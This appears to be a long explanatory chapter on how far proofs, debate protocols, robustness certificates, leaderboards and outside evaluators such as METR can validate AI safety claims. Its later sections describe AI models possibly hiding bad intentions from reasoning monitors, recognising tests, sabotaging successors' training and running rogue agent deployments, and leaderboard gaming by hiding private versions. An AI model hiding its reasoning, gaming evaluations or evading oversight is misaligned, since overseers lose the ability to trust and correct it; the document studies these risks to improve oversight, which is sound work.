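A dispute about physics illustrates the problem when the organization that produces a proof also publicizes it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the first part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI convened five outside physicists, who checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.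 *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critic's blog post, replies that the result does not amount to half of the official problem. It also objects that OpenAI described a companion result as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction has no Higgs field. None of these objections concerns a step in the derivation, so a kernel cannot help settle them.

### Where the bugs were in verified software

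Proof assistants can also prove things about programs, which should help with the gap between a model and its implementation. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works on three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems store copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when messages are lost or machines crash. Their developers had published machine-checked proofs that the code was correct. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, fed it bad network traffic, and found 16 bugs.

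| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk) | 11 | A user could hide an extra command inside a request, after which the server gave wrong answers |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions the tool approved incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The written requirements allowed a system to carry out the same request twice |

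Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would always return a client's whole request. The call sometimes returns only part of a request, and when it did, the server crashed. Chapar's algorithms needed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols themselves, which the proofs covered, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have plenty of such bugs. So the proofs worked as intended, and the failures clustered in the few hundred lines where verified code met everything else. Three research prototypes are a small sample, though, and the search concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere. The researchers then built a toolkit that tests only those boundaries, and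 it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A validator with only a week to examine a verified system should probably focus on the boundaries too.

### Debate: theorems about an AI safety protocol

Few AI safety protocols have theorems of their own. The main example is debate, which is meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving two AI systems the same question and having them argue in short statements until a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

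They proved that every problem in a class called PSPACE has a fast judge for which debate with optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Fast" means that the time is limited in the same way. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. Without help, a fast judge can settle only problems with fast solutions. If one AI system presents an answer for the judge to check, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. In theory, debate lets the judge settle much harder problems than either of these methods.

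Their example is counting the prime numbers below a large limit, such as a trillion. Alice, one of the debaters, states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that one number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

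The proof takes two sentences. Write q for the question, x₀, x₁ and so on for the debaters' statements, and H for the judge, who outputs 1 for "yes". Then Alice can win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which means that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. A textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem has this form. There is little in the derivation for a proof checker to worry about.

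The theory depends almost entirely on its assumptions. It assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can require unlimited computing power, and that the judge is an algorithm that never gets tired or misled. It also assumes that debaters cannot fake the parts of a document or image they reveal. Irving and colleagues called the theory an analogy and wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question in any given setting. In their small experiment, a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 88.9% of digits when two agents debated which pixels to reveal, up from 59.4%.

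### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but they could not fix the problem that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

A variation on the prime-counting game shows why this breaks the protocol. Let N be a 2,048-bit number, the size of a common type of encryption key, and suppose it is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that N is prime. Bob knows that she is wrong because a fast test proves it, but the judge can't follow the mathematics behind the test. So Alice argues that N has no divisor between 2 and its square root. She splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains one, which she can do without knowing where the divisor is. One of these claims is false, but neither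 she nor Bob can tell which without factoring N, and nobody knows how to factor numbers of that size. If Bob challenges the wrong half, Alice is left defending a true statement, so to win he would have to guess correctly hundreds of times in a row.

This does not contradict the 2018 theorem, because a perfect debater with unlimited computing power would factor N and win. But nobody will ever build such a debater, so the flaw is in the theorem's model of the debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why more careful protocols have the same problem. An AI system may have a short route to an answer, but the version that a human can check step by step may be far too long even for the AI system to write out. The debaters can therefore explore only a few branches of it, and the dishonest debater can arrange the branches so that nobody knows which one contains the error.

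Insiders found this flaw. Christiano co-wrote the 2018 paper. Filan (2021) introduced Barnes in an interview as a researcher at OpenAI, where the idea came from, and Irving gave feedback on drafts of the report. That counts against any simple rule that designers can't find flaws in their own work. It probably helped that debate was a research proposal and no product launch depended on a good result. It also helped that the researchers ran debates and watched what people did, because checking the theorem would not have revealed the flaw.

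In 2025, Irving also published the main reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. The abstract, on the website of the British institute AISI, describes the earlier problem as one in which a dishonest debater, using a strategy that takes little computation, forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem. Under the new rules, Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues from there.

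Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and Bob knows only that one of them is wrong. He can give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 37% (0.999^1000), so the conclusion looks doubtful. Alice can give better estimates than Bob's only if she can tell which step is false, and in an obfuscated argument she can't.

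But an honest Alice faces the same estimates. If all 1,000 of her steps are true, she has to show repeatedly that 99.9% is slightly too low. The theorem therefore assumes that she has a "stable" argument, roughly one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. The protocol is better at stopping false arguments than at getting every true answer accepted. Nobody knows whether the questions people most want to ask a powerful AI system have stable arguments, and nobody can work it out from the mathematics.

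*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts mixed results from experiments with debate. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not make human judges more accurate at answering questions about short stories, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that it did, on questions from the same collection. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, as the theory requires. These experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could score the judges, but most safety claims about future systems can't be checked that way.

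### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Other proofs concern a particular neural network. An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate rules this out for one input and one kind of change. Formally, if f(x) is the label the network gives to input x, a certificate with radius ε guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

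For a very simple classifier, the proof is one line. Suppose the network multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the total changes by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). If a picture's total is further than that from zero, the answer cannot change, so the picture has a certificate. Real networks have many layers, and verifiers have to track the possible changes through all of them. Exact methods become very slow, and faster methods use loose bounds that fail to certify many safe inputs. Randomised smoothing works on larger networks. It classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Because it relies on sampling, its certificates hold only with high probability.

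A robustness certificate shows that small changes to an input won't change the network's label for it, but not that the label is correct. It covers fog or a different camera angle only if someone has defined those changes mathematically. For chatbots, a "small change" is hard to define, since adding the word "not" to a request is a tiny edit that can reverse its meaning.

Even the narrow guarantee can fail on a real computer. Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 at once gives 16,777,218. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore slightly change a network's output. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They adjusted an image's brightness until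 the verifier could only just certify it, then searched near the edge of the certified region and found images that the network got wrong when it ran, although the verifier had certified that there were none. They also built a network to fool a verifier of the faster kind.

These errors are tiny, and verifiers can allow for them by using more conservative arithmetic. But Jia and Rinard found a mismatch between model and implementation even in one of the easiest cases for verification, where the whole system is a known list of multiplications and additions.

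### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything that matters
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
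- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Take an AI system that controls an insulin pump. The world model would contain equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with ranges to cover the differences between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar must never drop below a certain level. The verifier would prove that the controller meets this specification for every patient within the ranges.

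The obvious objection is that nobody can prove that the world model or the specification is right. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, no model of the physical world is good enough to support strong guarantees. Getting the specification right is already a problem for ordinary software. Several companies now want to use AI and Lean to prove programs free of bugs, including a startup co-founded by Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first write down how each program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people start using it. It's far harder to specify "do no serious harm" than "never write outside this block of memory".

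Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues answer that the world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities wherever people are unsure, as long as the proof covers the whole range. It only needs to be accurate about things relevant to the specification. Experts can read it and argue about it, which they can't do with the inside of a neural network. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens, and switch the AI system to a safe fallback if the two diverge.

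This is a good answer for narrow jobs like the pump, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose system. A cautious model covers only the possibilities that somebody thought to include, and Burrows, Abadi and Needham didn't think to include Mallory's trick. If the modellers allow almost anything to happen, the verifier can't prove that any useful system is safe. The monitor helps only if the divergence appears before the harm. The strongest point in the programme's favour is that it forces developers to write down their assumptions, which gives outsiders something definite to attack even if nobody ever completes the final proof.

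### Proving that a test took place

Zero-knowledge proofs address the more modest problem that outsiders often can't see the model at all. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Later it can prove that the model with that fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions, and anybody can check the proof without seeing the weights. South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to do this for whole benchmark scores. For large models, producing the proof still takes vastly more computation than running the test. If proofs come to need less computation, a developer could prove that it didn't make up its scores and that it tested the same weights it later released.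 But the proof shows only that somebody ran a given computation. The questions might have been too easy, the model might have recognised the test, or the developer might have run twenty tests and published a proof for only the best result.

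## What happens when outsiders retest what developers report?

Most of the numbers in a system card are self-reported, meaning the developer ran the test and published the score. No one appears to have rerun a large and representative sample of AI companies' safety tests, so what share of the results would hold up is unknown. Better evidence comes from related areas, where outsiders repeated the tests or counted what the developers had left out.

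### Defences that passed their inventors' tests

Many published techniques, called defences, aim to keep an AI system working properly when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. Their inventors normally test them first, and other researchers have since retested some of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defences, of which two held up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen, and none held up. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, October 2025) retested twelve, and at most a few held up.

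These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the retesters chose what to examine. In 2020 they picked thirteen that looked interesting (Carlini, 2020, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*). The defences also came from research papers, and a company about to release a product may test more or less thoroughly than researchers do.

Most of the inventors in the 2020 group had made a real effort. In ten of the thirteen papers, they had tried to break their own defence with a test designed for it. The inventors had also argued at length that their results did not come from a well-known testing mistake, but they had made that mistake.

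Carlini doesn't think anybody sets out to do a bad evaluation. Good evaluations take time, and somebody who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to spend more months trying to break it, since journals and conferences rarely accept negative results. Inventors also tend to test against the failures they had in mind when they designed the defence. Cryptographers have the same problem when they write the model for their own proof.

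After a bad result, developers look for a bug or improve the design, but a good result looks like the end of the project. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence, and only ten of the defences work. Every team tests honestly, but the tests miss the problem in one out of five defences that don't work. The 72 teams that find a failure go back to work or give up. The other 28 publish, and 18 of their defences, almost two thirds, don't work.

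Peer review can catch some of these errors, but Carlini counted between 50 and 100 papers on defences at each of the three main machine learning conferences, and too few reviewers knew how to check them.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Public rankings should be harder to get wrong in this way, because the developer chooses neither the questions nor the judges. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

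In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers, held between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

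Every score includes some luck because it depends on a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions and publishes the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the published score will on average be too high by about 0.56σ for two versions, 1.5σ for ten, and 2σ for 27.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

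The operator, Arena, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can keep the higher of two scores benefits from noise. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, keeping the higher score gains the developer about 6 points on average without improving anything. The pair of different versions is weaker evidence of a problem, because voters may really have preferred one of them, and developers are supposed to pick the better version.

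The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the same simulation, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena calculated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of contests, so on Arena's figures private testing could reorder closely matched models but could not make a poor model look excellent.

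Arena also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's reply did not address the unpublished scores. He argued that if a company can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers, the leaderboard encourages gaming and the public loses useful information about how well the company is doing.

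Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say their experience as competitors prompted the study. Arena was defending its product. Arena's promise to collect new votes deals fairly well with lucky scores, as long as the listed model is the one customers get, but readers still won't know how many other versions it beat.

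Developers that host their own models can also learn from the leaderboard, because they see the requests visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) together received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

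Many rankings are too imprecise for hidden testing to matter much. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. For 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the evidence did not show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no private testing. A model near the top may still be clearly better than one near the bottom. Of the other three leads, one would lose its statistical support if the developer had secretly tried three versions, and another survived every correction for hidden testing that they applied. The number of secret versions is not enough to work out the right correction, because sibling models tend to make the same mistakes. A set of 27 siblings might offer only as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated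 models.

Comparisons in developers' own reports are often even harder to interpret. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models. Only eight of the developers had rerun the rival models under the same conditions as their own. The reports made 73 claims that a new design or training feature was an advance, and 19 of those came with a controlled test of the model with and without the feature. Two AI models did most of the coding and a third settled their disagreements, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The claims concern performance, not safety, but the habit of reporting a single flattering comparison would be at least as worrying in a safety report.

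### What developers leave out

Many products have no published safety results to retest. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little human involvement. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They also recorded eight items about safety for each agent, such as how the developer limits what it can do, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty.

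Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, so an empty entry means they found no public information, not that the developer did no work. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They counted only information about the agent as a whole, not tests of the underlying model. Companies that build on a well-tested model from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore look less careful than they may be, but the choice is reasonable because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it can send emails and spend money. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that acts on the user's behalf, was among the most autonomous agents in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it by anybody, although outside security researchers had reported several vulnerabilities in 2025.

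*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published with new models to 248 later sources, most of them entirely by third parties. The researchers scored each source on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A source got 0 for not mentioning a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties averaged 2.64.

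Part of this gap probably comes from how the sources were collected. The third-party work came from searches for evaluations of each topic, so an outside paper that ignored privacy would not have turned up as a privacy evaluation, whereas a developer's report that ignored it scored 0. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good its methods were. The study therefore shows that people who read only the developers' reports would learn very little about most of these topics, but not that outsiders do better tests.

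Changes over time are more informative because they compare developers with their own earlier reporting. Meta reported on bias in detail for its earlier models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Reporting on environmental costs dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though companies had already shown they could report them. One of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed, who worked at a for-profit developer, said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Ten interviews is a small sample, but this explanation fits the pattern in the reports.

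### Why sponsored drug trials look better

Medicine has much better data on what happens when organisations test their own products. Most clinical trial reports name the funder, so researchers can compare manufacturer-funded trials with the rest. The standard comparison is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were about 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked. If 60% of the other trials were favourable, about 76% of the sponsored ones would be.

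*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later study, reports a similar pattern in 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). These percentages are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors pay more attention to treatments that work, and trials of those treatments are cited more. Results were not clearly different when the company's own analysts had done all the statistics.

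Three things could produce such a gap. The first is a biased test. A company can run a trial well and still make it easy to pass, for example by comparing its new drug with a low dose of an old one. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did no worse than other trials on the usual checks of quality, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the drug. Those checks mainly cover how people carried out a trial, so they can miss an easy comparison.

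Selective publication can produce the same gap even if every test is fair. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the US drug regulator's files with what had appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 had not been published and 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive. Turner's group could discover this without the slow work of repeating trials because the companies had to register them with the regulator before they knew the results. AI developers keep no comparable public register of safety tests, so an outsider who reads a good score usually can't tell how many attempts came before it.

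The third possibility, an innocent one, is that drug companies' trials come out well more often because the drugs in them really are better. A company tends to drop drugs that did badly in small trials before it pays for a large one. Similarly, an AI developer might invite outside testers only after its model has passed the same kind of test internally, in which case the good results would be accurate.

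The 1.27 figure combines all three, so it doesn't measure how much companies exaggerate. The retests of AI defences are easier to interpret, although there are far fewer of them. In those studies outsiders tested the same defences as the inventors, so the failures can't be explained by inventors knowing which defences were worth testing. The original tests were too weak to reveal the failures. The identical copies on the leaderboard show that selective publication can raise a score even when there is no difference in quality for developers to know about.

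### The case for developers' own tests

Developers can test a model while they are still training it, when problems are easiest to fix and no outsider has a copy. All the retests of defences came after publication. For a model with dangerous abilities, that would be too late to prevent the first misuse, and for an open-weight model it would be too late to withdraw the model.

Developers also know things that would take an outsider months to learn, such as what was in the training data, which earlier versions misbehaved, and which safeguards their own engineers don't trust. They have access to the model's internals, which Anthropic needed for its experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reuel and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot measure the energy a company used for training or the conditions of its data workers unless the company provides the underlying figures. Only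 about 8% of the developers' reports said anything about those workers, and third parties had barely covered them either.

Private testing helps companies find out which version of a model is best before they release one. Singh and colleagues accept this, but propose a public limit on the number of versions tested at a time, such as three, and permanent publication of every score. Developers could then keep testing but couldn't hide the failures.

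The reliability of a developer's tests probably depends on who would suffer from a failure. Reuel and colleagues found that developers covered offensive and otherwise sensitive content most consistently, and interviewees said companies worry about its effect on their reputation. Topics where the harm falls mostly on other people got less attention. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. A disaster caused by misuse would badly damage the developer, so it has a strong reason to look for dangerous abilities. But most of the harm would still fall on the public, and the developer also has a reason to stop looking once its results are good enough to launch.

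Outsiders need more than the finished model to check a developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments use only public information and products, from which assessors can rarely learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. This is partly why METR now reviews some companies' risk reports from the inside.

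## How do independent evaluators work with a developer?

An outside evaluation of an AI company usually starts with a negotiation in which the evaluator and the developer agree on a question, sign a confidentiality contract, and decide which models, documents and employees the evaluator can access. The evaluator then runs tests, asks questions and writes a draft. The developer points out factual mistakes and asks for redactions, and then one or both of them publish findings. There is no standard process, and the details affect how much the final verdict can be trusted.

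### Three jobs for an outsider

The scope of an independent evaluation depends on why the developer wants an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers fund, describes three functions for these evaluators, based mainly on what its member companies do or have considered doing.

The first function is confirmation, in which the evaluator examines the developer's own work. The most direct way is to rerun the tests, usually only those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. The evaluator can also review the method without running anything, for instance by checking whether a pathogen test measures the ability to build a weapon or only familiarity with microbiology. METR's *Updates* include one such review, from October 2025, of OpenAI's experiments on its open-weight model gpt-oss. Or the evaluator can look for weak steps in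 the whole argument, from test results to safety conclusion. The Forum calls this a holistic review, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly of this kind.

An evaluator brought in for robustness uses different methods from the developer's or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. METR conducted this kind of evaluation before release for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

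Supplementation means lending the developer knowledge or staff it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who can design a test of laboratory skills. This is useful, but it isn't validation, because the specialists are helping to produce the evidence for a claim rather than checking the claim. If the same specialists later review the developer's conclusions, they are partly reviewing their own work.

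The Forum is fairly open about what each kind of check misses. A review of methods can't catch bugs that appear only when the test runs. A holistic review relies on documents, which describe how the safeguards are supposed to work. Evaluators who bring their own methods vary in quality. But the Forum also recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary", and in practice the developer decides what is necessary. In one of the best-documented engagements so far, evaluators made their most useful discovery by asking for more information.

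### One review from start to finish

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report as practice for ones that its safety policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

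Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument in its sabotage risk report and on the passages Anthropic planned to redact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes an appendix on how the work went. Their mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR understood that the purpose of this review was to prevent leaks and that Anthropic would not be approving METR's conclusions, but this understanding was informal.

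On 20 August Anthropic gave the draft report to a small group at METR. The group could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first it could not discuss the material with the rest of METR. Anthropic also gave the group a draft critique by its own internal stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. METR had already made its own measurements of the model in earlier work, so for this review it mostly read and asked questions.

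For the questions, METR used an "assurance checklist", which it had introduced that summer in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist sets out assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, and asks the developer to confirm or deny each one. For example:

- Nobody has trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.
- METR has had access to every tool and setting that makes the model perform better.
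- Nobody has trained the model's written reasoning to look innocent.

If one of these is false, good test results may mean very little, and an outsider can't easily discover that by testing the model. The developer is in a much better position to know. A written answer also commits the company to a claim, and its employees may notice if that claim is false. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers.

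Anthropic's answers remain confidential, but METR describes what happened with one of them. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and the people monitoring them look there for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for revealing such intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that its training had involved a negligible amount of this pressure. METR's request for details led Anthropic to look again, and it found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest.

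METR also wanted to compare the answers with what individual employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence about a company of Anthropic's size. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although its view of the model's abilities depended partly on them.

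Then both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists three and nine, as Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. The fixes improved the report but made the review harder to interpret, because readers can't tell how the argument looked before METR helped. METR has since addressed this by publishing more of the history. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section on automated research. The original review found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and the updated one took account of the changes Anthropic had promised.

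METR considered what the redactions in the pilot report covered, whether Anthropic's reasons for them were good, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of the redacted material affected METR's disagreements. Most of the material concerned training methods and differences between models, which competitors could have used. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but it persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of the one redacted part that METR's conclusions depended on. Anthropic did not change METR's review, which was published on 28 October, about ten weeks after the process began.

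METR agreed that the risk was low. One of its remaining disagreements was that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning, in which case Anthropic's alignment tests could rule out less than Anthropic thought. METR was not very worried, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. A year later, the case for low risk depended much more on limited capability.

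### Four companies at once

An evaluator that reviews a company's report is limited to what the report covers. In February 2026 METR started a pilot in which it wrote its own assessment, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

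The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could redact anything confidential about itself. Until it approved its information for publication, it could also withdraw without any announcement, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

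METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This conclusion covers the companies as a group, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so no single company can treat it as validation of its own safety claims.

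The pilot did improve the timing of the check. Most evaluations happen when a company releases a model, by which time its staff may have been using it for months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that for risks from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), periodically assessing the whole company looks much more promising than evaluating models at release.

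### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its proof

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report that raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about this risk, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

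In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

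The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

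An invented example shows why the reasons behind a risk estimate matter. The risk here is the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The developer and the evaluator agree that the first chance is 1%. The developer puts the other two at 1% and 10%, for a total risk of one in 100,000. The evaluator doesn't trust the evidence about goals or safeguards, so it puts them at 20% and 50%, for a total of one in 1,000. Both might call their total low. But if the developer then builds a model that certainly could cause a catastrophe, and the other two estimates stay the same, the developer's total rises to one in 1,000 and the evaluator's to one in ten.

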